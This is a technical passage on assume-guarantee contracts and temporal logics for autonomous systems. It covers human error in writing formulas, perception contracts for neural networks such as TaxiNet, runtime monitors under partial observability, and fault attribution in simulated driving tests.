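The usual contrast, in which LTL handles discrete events and STL handles continuous quantities, combines several choices that an engineer can make separately. Metric temporal logic (MTL) keeps LTL's true-or-false statements but adds time intervals. The braking rule in MTL is

G(danger → F[0, 0.5] brake).

Furia and Rossi treat LTL as the special case of MTL in which every interval runs from zero to infinity. STL is MTL with inequalities over signals as its basic statements. MTL fits a rule such as "a human must acknowledge the alarm within 10 seconds", which has a deadline but no physical quantity to measure. The intervals make proofs harder. Over discrete time, deciding whether an MTL formula can be satisfied is EXPSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder than the PSPACE-complete problem for LTL. Over continuous time, the problem is undecidable unless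 there is a limit on how fast the statements can change.

LTL modulo theories keeps discrete steps but allows arithmetic and other data in its basic statements. *ScenicProver* writes its contracts in the version for finite traces. One statement requires the speed at each step to be no greater than the speed at the next, so the car never slows down. STL's basic inequalities use values at a single moment, so an engineer would have to add a delayed copy of the speed signal to write the same rule. In the emergency-braking example, one contract requires full braking whenever the measured distance falls to a safety buffer plus the largest possible sensor error.

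This language can express numbers, but its standard form does not provide a margin. It is also so expressive that checking whether one contract refines another can be undecidable, so *ScenicProver* lets the user supply a proof for a proof-checking program to verify. Writing the proofs for the braking example by hand took significant time, whereas an AI coding assistant wrote those for a drone example of similar complexity in a few minutes. Every proof has to pass the checker, whoever writes it, but passing does not show that the contract states what the engineer meant.

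### Whether people read and write formulas correctly

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people who already knew some LTL: 57 students from one year of a logic course, 11 from another year, and 29 researchers.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Wrong answers, English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

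Every group did worse at writing formulas than at reading them, and the most common writing error was a missing "always". In the braking rule, omitting it leaves danger → (brake ∨ X(…)), which applies only to the first sample of the drive. If the drive starts on an empty road, the monitor outputs "true" at once and never checks the brakes. When reading, about half of the 57 students forgot that "until" requires its second part to happen eventually. The two versions of the refund rule differ in this requirement.

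The evidence on STL comes from a harder task. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people specifications for a team in a game of capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. They tended to answer that every plan would win, and when a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. This is worrying for contract reviews, where reviewers have to find runs that meet the contract but still end in a collision.

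The 13 people familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were just as confident when they were wrong. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the formula as a tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English.

These studies do not show which logic is easier to review, since the tasks and participants differed. Neither examined engineers working on their own safety contracts, and those engineers would know the system better and have more time. The studies do undermine the common claim that a temporal-logic contract is readable simply because it is formal. Siu and colleagues found that none of 25 papers making such claims had tested them on people other than the authors.

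Requirement templates are one way to reduce writing errors. The engineer fills in the blanks of a sentence such as "whenever P, then Q within T seconds", and a tool produces G(P → F[0, T] Q). The template supplies the "always" and puts the deadline in the right place, but it cannot prevent a wrong threshold or a missing requirement. English text did not help readers in the experiment by Siu and colleagues, so templates probably help authors more than reviewers.

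Examples may help reviewers more. Siu and colleagues suggest showing sample runs beside a specification, or asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies a similar idea to writing specifications. A person labels traces as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language, and a program works out the LTLf formula. Training is another option. *Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game that teaches the basics of reading temporal logic, but does not measure how much players learn.

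Even without such tools, an engineer can run the monitor on a few short traces whose correct verdicts are obvious. For the braking rule, one trace should start on an empty road, have danger appear at the seventh sample, and include no braking afterwards. A formula that is missing its "always" wrongly accepts this trace, which exposes the mistake before the car is on the road.

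## Writing contracts for learned components

The braking rule uses a distance and a brake pressure, and the car has an instrument to measure each. A contract for the camera network also has to refer to whether a vehicle is really there and how far away it is, but the car relies on the network to find that out.

No formula over pixels defines a stationary vehicle, so the guarantee compares the network's output with ground truth, the actual state of the road when the camera took the picture. For example, it might require the reported distance to be within 2 metres of the true distance. The assumption names conditions outside the network that affect its errors, such as rain, darkness, dirt on the lens or the width of the vehicle ahead. It must not include a condition such as "the network recognises the vehicle", because then even a very poor network would satisfy the contract.

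Someone also has to choose which conditions to list. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, assume that experts will name the dominant ones. If the experts forget low sun on a wet windscreen, neither the contract's assumption nor the tests will cover it.

### Ground truth on the road

A simulator can supply the true distance, and people can label recorded drives, but a car on the road has neither. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* points out that a perception network is used because the system may lack access to the actual values. A runtime monitor therefore has to check a substitute for the guarantee, and every common substitute misses some failures.

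One option is to compare sensors. *ScenicProver* models a car with a radar, a laser and a camera, and sends the median of their three distances to the braking system. If two of the three are within 2 metres of the truth, so is the median, whatever the third returns. Suppose a motorcycle is 30 metres ahead. The radar returns 60 metres because the motorcycle is narrow, the laser returns 30 and the camera 31, so the median is 31. If the camera also misjudges the motorcycle and returns 55, the median is 55, even though the laser is correct. The comparison works only if the sensors fail for different reasons.

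A monitor can also check whether successive reports are consistent. At 15 m/s and 10 frames per second, a stationary vehicle gets 1.5 metres closer with each frame. If the reported distance to that vehicle drops from 35 to 20 metres from one frame to the next, at least one report is wrong. But a network that places the vehicle 5 metres too far away in every frame passes this check, and so does a network that never reports the vehicle.

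Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each detection. In simulated scenes from Miao and colleagues, rain and fog lower the score for a nearby vehicle, so a low score is a useful warning. The weather also makes the network miss a vehicle completely, and since a missed vehicle has no score, only another sensor can reveal the failure. A high score can be wrong too, because the network computes it from the same image that caused the error.

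### Contracts written by hand

An engineer can write a contract by dividing the operational design domain according to what is known about each sensor. In the emergency-braking example from *ScenicProver*, the radar's manufacturer guarantees a maximum error if the car ahead is at least a certain width. The laser's manufacturer guarantees one when there is no rain or snow in the air, and the camera has no guarantee.

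When both conditions hold, two of the three sensors are accurate, and a machine-checked proof shows that the median is accurate whatever the camera returns. These conditions cover 35% of the situations in the model. A second contract, supported by simulation, covers the other 65%. An operation called weak merge joins the two into a contract that applies whenever either assumption holds. The merged contract guarantees only that at least one of the two original guarantees holds, so if they are the same, it keeps that guarantee in full.

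After eight hours of simulation, this method established with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs. Testing the car without the manufacturers' guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55% for the same time and confidence. The car is equally safe in both cases, but the guarantees give the engineer more evidence for the same computing time. For example, if 100 simulated drives all succeed, the standard lower bound on the success rate at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/100), or 93.3%. If a proof already covers 35% of drives, the same 100 simulations count as about 154 drives, and the bound rises to 95.6%.

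A second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, gave a smaller gain. The rated conditions of its sensors and motors covered 53% of the situations, and the bound after eight hours was 99.81% instead of 99.61%.

These figures depend on the manufacturers' guarantees, which the analysis assumes, and apply only to the simulated system. *ScenicProver* leaves the difference between simulation and road to future work. In the braking example, the "camera" adds a small random error to the true distance instead of using a trained network, so the example doesn't test how the method copes with a network that misses a vehicle completely.

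### Deriving the contract from the whole system

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* derives what a network must deliver from the safety requirements of the whole system. Its example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line from a picture of an airport taxiway. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft, which must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

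The method computes the weakest assumption that the controller can make about the network, which is also the least that the network must guarantee. It has six steps:

1. Model the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite-state machine. In the coarsest version, the position is left, centre or right and the heading is left, straight or right, so there are nine possible estimates.
2. Check that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. This exposes faults in the controller before anyone blames the network.
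3. Let the estimates take any value, add an error state for violations, and hide all events that the contract will not mention.
4. Work backwards from the error state and mark every state in which the network can no longer prevent a violation.
5. Make the machine deterministic, and treat a sequence of estimates as unsafe if it might lead to a violation.
6. Allow all sequences that the model can never produce, then delete the error state. The sequences that remain form the assumption.

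If the contract mentions both true and estimated positions, the method also yields requirements for single images. Suppose the aircraft is right of the centre line and heading further right. In the model, it must turn left at once to avoid leaving the taxiway or exceeding the permitted angle. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates: the correct one, "right of centre, heading right", and two that are wrong but harmless, "right of centre, heading straight" and "on the centre line, heading right".

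The paper also gives error rates for the network, measured on 11,108 images. If errors in position and heading are independent, as in the paper's model, the estimate in this situation is completely correct 31% of the time and meets the derived requirement 74% of the time. The requirement is much easier to meet than full accuracy, but this network would still fail it about one time in four.

For use at run time, the contract can mention only the estimates. The resulting monitor is small, with 7 states for a model of 99 states. The finest version had 301 states for a model of 92,709 and took 82 seconds to compute. The monitor doesn't need ground truth because the aircraft starts from a known position, the estimates determine the steering commands, and in the model those commands determine where the aircraft goes. The monitor in effect tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning, so its verdicts would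 become unreliable if a gust of wind pushed the real aircraft sideways.

This approach does not work for the car and the stationary vehicle, because the car's commands don't determine where another vehicle has stopped. A long series of "no vehicle" reports is harmless on an empty road but leads to a collision on a blocked one. An assumption about the reports alone would have to rule out such a series, and then the car could hardly drive. The paper notes that for some systems no assumption about the estimates alone is enough. The car's contract needs a second source of information, such as the radar.

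### Learning the permitted errors from data

A perception contract gives, for each true state x, the set R(x) of outputs that the network may return. Miao and colleagues state two conditions for it:

- Conformance: in every listed environment and every state in a chosen safe region, the network's actual output belongs to R(x).
- Correctness: whenever the output belongs to R(x), the controller keeps the system inside the safe region.

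For the car, R could contain every reported distance within 2 metres of the true one. The planner already allows for an error of that size, so correctness holds. A larger set would make conformance easier for the network, but the reports could then be too inaccurate for the planner to stop the car in time. A learning method has to find sets that satisfy both conformance and correctness.

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues construct such sets from the system's safety requirements, recorded data and an analysis of the programs that use the network's output. Miao and colleagues describe the method as fitting sets with straight-line boundaries to pairs of true states and network outputs. Program analysis then verifies correctness, while conformance is tested against data.

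Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, instead represent the contract as a decision tree, a series of simple tests on the state. They learned contracts for a lane-tracking system in an electric vehicle and for a farm robot that follows rows of crops. They found that the contracts generalized well to test images recorded while the systems ran. This is good evidence about similar roads and fields, but it does not prove conformance.

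*Refining perception contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) later extended the idea from lane keeping, with 3 state variables, to harder flight-control systems with 6 and 12. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the contract to find the operational design domain. The method uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target state that must keep shrinking. It searches for the range of lighting and other conditions in which the function shrinks for every output the contract permits. An engineer can then use that range as the assumption.

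A monitor can't check a perception contract directly, because R(x) depends on the true state. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract, computing the set of true states that could have produced the network's output. If fog makes the camera overestimate distances, a report of 30 metres might correspond to any true distance from 24 to 31 metres. The controller then acts as though the true distance were 24 metres, the riskiest of these. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024) also learn such a set, which contains the true value with high probability.

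Miao and colleagues tested their version on simulated cruise control, with one network that finds the car ahead and another that finds the lane. They recorded about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs under 20 weather settings. They used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of one. The test combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering programs into 54 scenarios.

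With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 scenarios safely. With the networks, it completed only the nine in clear weather, and in the other 45 it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction rescued 33 of those 45 and added 2.8% to the average driving time. Although the networks and the learned sets stayed the same, the correction rescued all 15 failed scenarios with one steering program, 12 with another and only 6 with the third.

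Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe if the set always contains the true state. They traced the 12 remaining failures to moments when the set did not contain the true state. On held-out data the set contained it only 91.2% of the time, so the proof does not strictly cover the 33 successes either, though they are experimental evidence that the correction helps.

### Why "always" rarely holds

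If a network breaks its guarantee in one frame out of 1,000, runs at 10 frames per second and makes independent errors, it has a 45% chance of at least one violation in the first minute. To keep the chance below 1% over an hour, it would have to fail in fewer than one frame in 3.6 million. Real errors come in clusters, which reduces the number of separate failures but makes each one last longer. The TaxiNet analysis also found that the probability that the network violates its assumption approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. A guarantee of "always" is therefore almost certain to fail eventually, and researchers have proposed several ways to put a probability into the contract.

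Li and colleagues, in their 2017 work on stochastic contracts, attach the probability to the basic inequality. Let x be the number of metres by which the reported distance exceeds the true one. In their stochastic STL, an engineer can write

G[0, 10] (P{x ≤ 2} ≥ 0.95).

At every moment in the next ten seconds, the probability that the overestimate is at most 2 metres must be at least 0.95. This is much weaker than requiring a 95% chance that the overestimate stays within 2 metres for the whole ten seconds. If errors were independent, a network that only just satisfied the formula would have a 0.6% chance of staying within that limit for 100 frames.

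This form is useful because software can turn it into ordinary arithmetic. If x has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the inequality becomes m + 1.645s ≤ 2. With a mean of 0.5 metres, the standard deviation may be at most 0.91 metres. Li and colleagues use such conversions, or cautious approximations to them, to check contracts and compute control commands for linear systems with known random disturbances. A camera network's errors have an unknown distribution that changes with the weather, so someone has to estimate it first. A runtime monitor also can't check the formula from one drive, because it gets only one value of x at each moment, which isn't enough to distinguish a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.5.

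*ScenicProver* attaches the probability to whole runs instead, so it can be estimated by counting the runs that satisfy the contract. This count includes runs in which the assumption is false, because they satisfy the contract vacuously. Suppose the contract assumes a clear view, the view is blocked in 60% of drives, and the network fails in 10% of the others. The contract then holds in 96% of all drives, but the network succeeds in only 90% of the drives with a clear view. An engineer should report both figures.

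A single probability also hides differences between conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", and keep a separate guarantee for each. They represent each guarantee in subjective logic, which records how much evidence supports a claim, how much counts against it and how much uncertainty remains. With their settings, a network that finds r out of n people has

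- an expected recall of (r + 1)/(n + 2), where recall is the share of the people present that the network finds;
- an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2).

Herd and colleagues tested a YOLOv12 detector on labelled road photographs.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
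| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure is almost the same as the one for clear days, so it does not reflect the poor result in fog. That result rests on only 22 people. If each person is an independent trial, a 95% range for the true recall is about 0.10 to 0.44, all of it well below the pooled figure. The evidence would be weaker still if the 22 people came from just a few photographs, as they may have. An expected recall of 0.25 is inadequate by any ordinary standard, although Herd and colleagues use the fog result as an example of a situation where recall "appears adequate" and only the evidence is lacking. The sensible response is to stop relying on the detector in fog until more data arrive.

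*CUBICS* can also combine the situations into an overall guarantee, weighted by how often each occurs. For detecting people, this gave the same expected recall as pooling the data but 21 times the uncertainty, because it includes the uncertainty about rare situations. When the situation is uncertain, the system divides each new observation among the candidates according to their probabilities. If the estimated probability of rain is 0.8, a missed person adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

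Mislabelled weather can distort the record for a rare situation. If 22 people seen on clear days, with a recall of 0.65, were added to the fog record by mistake, the expected recall in fog would rise from 0.25 to 0.44 and its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.043. The record would then look better and more certain than it should, although Herd and colleagues conclude that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false precision.

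The number of situations also grows quickly. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data. The method does not discount old evidence either, so a detector that has deteriorated can keep a good record for a long time. The system also can't count a miss until it has confirmation that a person was there, which on the road comes later, if at all, from human labels or another sensor. *CUBICS* can therefore show which guarantees to trust on the next drive, but not whether the network has just missed someone.

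### The assumption that nobody can check

A critic could object that these methods only move the problem into their assumptions, since each analysis assumes the hardest claim. The safety of the taxiing aircraft depends on the network's estimates, the correction for fog depends on conformance, and the braking bound depends on the manufacturers' guarantees. The TaxiNet paper concedes that formally checking the camera and network against the derived assumption is infeasible.

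The objection is right that none of these methods proves a trained network will behave well on a real road. But the remaining claim is easier to test than the original one, because a test team can measure how often the reported distance is within 2 metres of the true distance on a dry road in daylight. The remaining claim can also be less demanding, as it was for TaxiNet, where the aircraft could tolerate some wrong estimates. The car can check part of the claim while driving by comparing the camera's readings with the radar's.

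Engineers can also write assumptions that the car itself can evaluate. No instrument directly measures whether "nothing blocks the view for 60 metres", but a monitor can check that "the rain sensor is dry, the sun is at least 10 degrees above the horizon, and the lens passed its last cleanliness check". The second assumption describes the right condition less accurately, so the car will sometimes not rely on the network when the network would have worked.

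The objection still applies to the list of conditions itself. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as complete as the division into situations. For example, an overturned trailer on a dry road at noon satisfies every part of the measurable assumption above, but the camera network may fail to report it.

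## Which party broke the contract

Suppose the camera network fails to report a stationary vehicle. If the lens was clean, the network broke its contract. If mud covered the lens, the contract's assumption of a clean lens failed, and the fault lies with whoever should have kept it clean. The car is in the same danger either way, but the two failures need different repairs. A monitor has to check the assumption and the guarantee separately to tell them apart.

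### What the implication hides

Checking only whether A → G is true works in a proof, where the engineers must also show what makes A true. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes its whole method depend on this requirement, treating a component's guarantee as meaningful only if its assumptions about the environment are supported. Those assumptions can lose their support at any time while the vehicle is on the road.

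In the formula G a → G g, a means that the view is clear and g means that the network met its deadline. One blocked frame makes the monitor's verdict permanently "true". Less obviously, the monitor can never output "false". Even after a real violation, when the network misses a deadline while the view is clear, the verdict stays inconclusive because the view could still become blocked later, which would make the formula true.

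An engineer can avoid the second defect by writing g W ¬a, which requires the network to meet its deadline until the view is first blocked. A monitor for this formula outputs "false" at the first missed deadline. Another option is G(a → g), which applies again whenever the view clears. But neither formula distinguishes a network that meets its deadline from one that is excused because the view is blocked, so the monitor still needs a separate verdict on whether the view is clear.

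The table shows the possible verdicts for one vehicle that comes within 40 metres. The assumption holds if the view has been clear since then, and the guarantee holds if the network reports the vehicle within half a second. "Undecided" means the deadline has not passed or the monitor lacks the data.

| Assumption | Guarantee | A → G | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | True | The network did what the contract requires |
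| Holds | Violated | False | The network broke the contract |
| Holds | Undecided | Undecided | The network still owes a report |
| Violated | Holds | True | The network worked although the contract did not require it |
| Violated | Violated | True | The contract excuses the network, and the car has no report |
| Violated | Undecided | True | The planner can no longer count on a report |
| Undecided | Holds | True | The network reported in time, perhaps in conditions the contract does not cover |
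| Undecided | Violated | Undecided | The car has no report, and the monitor cannot tell why |
| Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | The monitor has no basis for a verdict |

The implication is true in five of the nine rows, including the one where the network misses a vehicle because of mud. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* also combines the two verdicts into one value for a language-model agent, but uses three possible values: idle, active and fail.

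When the network breaks the contract, the engineers should sometimes change the contract instead of the network. If the network misses an overturned trailer on a dry road at noon, the verdict counts against the network, but the engineers may decide that the contract was too broad and add a condition to the assumption. Likewise, if the network keeps reporting vehicles in heavy rain, that is some evidence for a wider assumption, but the planner should not rely on the wider assumption until the engineers have tested it.

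### Following a failure back through the car

One component's guarantee is often another's assumption, so a single fault can produce several violations. A component is at fault if its assumption held and its guarantee failed. Suppose the network reports a vehicle 20 metres ahead, the planner brakes immediately, and the car hits the vehicle at 5 m/s. The planner's contract assumes a report from at least 24.5 metres away, so the planner is not at fault. The network's guarantee failed, so the network is at fault if its contract's assumption of a clear view held.

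*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies contracts in this way to Alice, a self-driving car that Caltech entered in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge. The perception component, the planner and the tracker each have a contract. The perception contract assumes that visibility is not poor and guarantees correct detection of the cars at an intersection. If Alice misses a car in fog, the visibility assumption has failed, so perception has not broken its contract.

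The order of log entries can also be misleading. Suppose the car checks its lens every ten seconds and the lens passes at 0 seconds. Mud hits it at 3 seconds, the network misses a vehicle at 5 seconds, and the next check fails at 10 seconds. The missed report appears in the log before the failed check, which makes the network look responsible. The checks show only that the mud arrived between 0 and 10 seconds, so the log should record the assumption as "undecided" at 5 seconds.

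### An alarm when the assumption fails

*Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) combines proof with monitoring. Engineers prove before deployment that the assumption implies the guarantee (A → G), and a monitor then raises an alarm if the assumption fails in operation (¬A → Alarm), so either the guarantee holds or someone is warned that it may not.

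Sokolsky and colleagues' monitor runs inside the component's program, which reads its inputs through a software library. The library can change the data before the program receives it, so the monitor cannot check the contract's assumption directly. It instead checks what they call the internal assumption, a version of the assumption about the data that the program receives.

Their example is a program that calculates the distance travelled from satellite positions. Each line of input should contain a time, a latitude between −90 and 90, and a longitude between −180 and 180, and the times must never decrease. A tool extracts the outline of the monitor from the program's code, and an engineer adds the limits on the values. Before deployment, a second check establishes that no correct input can raise an alarm.

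Sokolsky and colleagues compare two versions of the program. One reads number by number and ignores line breaks, while the other reads a whole line and uses its first three numbers. Both versions get the same monitor and pass the check for false alarms, but they respond very differently to changes in the input.

| Change in the input | Version that reads numbers | Version that reads lines |
|---|---|---|
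| A new sensor adds altitude to each line | The numbers shift, and the monitor raises repeated alarms | The program ignores the altitude and works correctly |
| The line breaks disappear | The program works correctly | The program reads only the first position, and the monitor raises no alarm |

With altitude added, the input might be "100 45 7 240" followed by "101 45 7 241". The version that reads numbers takes the altitude, 240, as the next time and 101 as a latitude. That exceeds the maximum latitude of 90, so the monitor raises an alarm. When the line breaks disappear, the version that reads lines finds only one valid position. Every value it reads is within limits, but the distance is wrong. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest ending the input with the number of positions so that the monitor could detect the loss.

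This small worked example does not show how often such monitors miss a deviation in practice, but the same problem can easily arise in a car. If the camera's software brightens dark images before passing them to the network, a monitor that reads the brightened images may not detect darkness. The monitor should read the camera's exposure setting instead. Sokolsky and colleagues consider placing the monitor inside the input library, where it would see the original data, but this would require detailed knowledge of how the library works.

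### Inferring what no instrument measures

A monitor usually observes only part of a system, and *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives this as a reason why verdicts can stay inconclusive. A model of the system can supply some of the missing information. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, build monitors that combine observations with such a model. The monitor keeps a list of all the states the system could be in. After each observation it removes the states that do not fit, and then it uses the model to work out which states can come next. It gives one of four verdicts:

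- true under the assumption, if every run of the model that fits the observations satisfies the property;
- false under the assumption, if every such run violates it;
- unknown, if some satisfy it and others violate it;
- out of model, if no run of the model fits.

Suppose that in the model, the lens self-test passes exactly when the lens is clean, and a dirty lens stays dirty until the washer runs. The test fails, and the washer stays idle for the next minute. The monitor marks the lens as dirty for the whole minute, although nothing measured it. If a second test then passes, no run of the model fits the observations, and the verdict becomes "out of model". Rain may have cleaned the lens, which the model does not allow for.

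The method also works for contracts, with the assumption A as the model and the guarantee G as the property. If the network misses a deadline while the view is clear, every run in which the view stays clear already contains the missed deadline, so the verdict is "false". A monitor for G a → G g would remain inconclusive. If the view becomes blocked later, the verdict changes to "out of model" and stays there, so the log has to keep the earlier verdict.

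Most monitors give no new information after a final verdict. Cimatti and colleagues add a reset, which starts a new evaluation at the current moment but keeps the monitor's information about the past. Suppose the property is "the camera never restarts" and the model allows at most one restart per drive. The first restart makes the verdict "false". After a reset the verdict is "true", because the model allows no further restart. A second restart changes the verdict to "out of model".

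*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) extends this approach to real-time deadlines, with observations whose values and times are both uncertain. In its experiments, assumptions allowed earlier verdicts and made it possible to monitor properties involving unobservable events. The verdicts in both works are only as reliable as the model, and an "out of model" verdict exposes an error in the model only when an observation contradicts it. For example, if mud slides off the lens by itself and no test follows, the monitor will keep reporting a dirty lens.

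### Learning when the network stops being reliable

For a trained network, the engineers may not know which conditions belong in the assumption at all. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, learn a monitor for these conditions from simulations. The monitor predicts that the system is about to leave the conditions in which it is safe, so it can raise an alarm before a violation. The method has five steps:

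1. Simulate many runs under varied conditions and record when the system breaks its safety requirement.
2. Keep only the features that the real system can observe reliably, such as the weather and the time of day. The output of the network itself is a poor choice, since the monitor is supposed to judge whether to trust it.
3. Cut the runs into short windows, so that the monitor does not depend on events long past.
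4. Label each window according to whether the system stays safe a set time later. That time should be long enough for a fallback to act.
5. Train a classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict the label from the window.

Torfah and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that TaxiNet was steering along a runway. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centre line in 10 seconds and stay there. They ran 500 simulations and first gave the learning program the weather, the time of day and the starting position. The resulting monitor raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, when the aircraft cast a shadow that caused the network to make errors. Alarms were much rarer in very cloudy weather.

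The aircraft still left the centre line near the markers 1,000 feet down the runway, where black skid marks covered the line. Torfah and colleagues added skid marks to the features and used windows of 10 time steps. The new monitor switched to a simulated human pilot after 10 steps over skid marks, and back to TaxiNet once the aircraft had passed them.

The shadow result partly answers the objection that experts may forget a condition, because the monitor found the dangerous hours without anyone naming shadows as a cause. But the learning program can use only the features that people give it, and in the case of the skid marks, someone had to look at the failures to see which feature was missing.

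A learned monitor can miss dangerous situations and raise false alarms. Torfah and colleagues trained their monitor to miss fewer dangerous situations at the expense of more false alarms, and they warn that people start to ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms. In the bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) tried a variation of the method on a car approaching a parked car, where each alarm triggers the brakes. The monitors kept collisions very rare with a stable rate of alarms in simple scenes, but they became oversensitive in more complex scenes, where alarms far outnumbered collisions.

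*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better safety and performance in two simulated driving scenarios when the monitor takes context into account.

### Estimating the risk of a violation

A monitor can estimate the probability of a violation instead of raising a yes-or-no alarm. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model, in which the system moves between hidden states and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. The paper's version gives a range for each probability of moving from one state to another, and the range narrows as more data arrive. The monitor reports the highest risk that the ranges allow.

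An example with one observation shows why the range matters. Suppose the lens is dirty in 1 to 5% of drives, and the image has low contrast in 90% of drives with a dirty lens and 10% of drives with a clean one. If the image has low contrast, the probability that the lens is dirty is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or 8%, at the lower end of the range. At the upper end it is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, which is the value a conservative monitor uses.

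Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with an ideal monitor that is given the true probabilities. On most of the models they tested, their monitors missed fewer dangerous runs than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold but raised slightly more false alarms. Ordinary hidden Markov models, which use a single value for each probability, underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs in a typical test with two robots. Two methods that learned directly from observations, without a model of the system, were much less accurate.

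The method works only if the states and the possible moves between them are known in advance. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some variables in a model of a board game, their monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one, and a run on a model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. A car's real surroundings have many more states, so an engineer would have to choose a small set that captures the main risks.

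### Contracts on an off-the-shelf driving agent

Goyal and colleagues ran an early test of separate contracts on InterFuser, a driving system they had not built. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, to run it on a three-lane highway with two other vehicles. A model checker generated 144 traffic situations, and they simulated each in two kinds of weather, for a total of 288 runs that took about 22 hours. The simulator supplied the true positions of all vehicles, so monitors could check every contract against ground truth.

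The perception contract allows an overestimate of at most 2 metres in the other vehicles' positions and requires perception to place each vehicle in the correct lane. The control contract requires braking whenever the estimated positions indicate danger, so a perception error does not count against control. A third contract requires the car as a whole to brake whenever there really is danger. Three more contracts describe the surroundings and limit how suddenly a safe gap can become unsafe.

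Every contract must hold throughout a run, so even a momentary failure violates it, whether or not that failure is related to a later crash. Goyal and colleagues therefore also examined the period before each crash, starting when the car entered its last unbroken stretch of danger.

| Contract | Runs with a violation (of 288) | Final stretches with a violation (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not hit a vehicle in front | 62 | 62 |
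| Perception keeps position errors within limits | 169 | 58 |
| Control brakes when the estimates show danger | 127 | 52 |
| The car brakes when there is danger | 151 | 57 |
| Braking from a safe gap keeps the gap safe | 10 | 0 |
| An ample gap does not become too short in one step | 146 | 0 |
| The car does not crash while the gap is safe | 2 | 0 |

In 57 of the 62 final stretches, the car failed to brake when it should have. Perception and control both broke their contracts in 51 of these, perception alone in 5 and control alone in 1. In two other crashes, perception broke its contract but the car met its braking requirement. In the remaining three crashes, neither the car nor any of its parts broke a contract.

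Goyal and colleagues then split control into a planner, which calculates how far ahead the road is free, and a decision component, which applies the brakes. Of the 52 control failures, 41 involved both parts, 8 only the planner and 3 only the decision component. Many errors occurred when another vehicle was only partly in the car's lane.

### Faulty components and faulty contracts

A violation can also come from a mistake in the contract or in the test equipment. Goyal and colleagues sort the possible causes by which contracts fail together.

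| What the monitors report | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| A contract about the surroundings fails | The contract forbids realistic behaviour; the engineers excluded that behaviour on purpose; or a constant in the model is wrong |
| A part fails, but the whole succeeds | The part has a fault that did no harm this time; its contract is too strong; or a safety margin is wrong |
| A part and the whole both fail | The part is faulty |
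| The whole fails, but every part succeeds | The test framework contains a mistake |

A contract is too strong if it forbids behaviour that the engineers would accept, and the remedy is to weaken it. Whether a contract is too strong is a matter of judgement. For example, when a vehicle straddled two lanes, InterFuser sometimes planned a path past it without braking. The contract requires braking, and Goyal and colleagues argue that an autonomous vehicle should brake there. An engineer who disagreed would weaken the contract, which would reduce the count of control failures.

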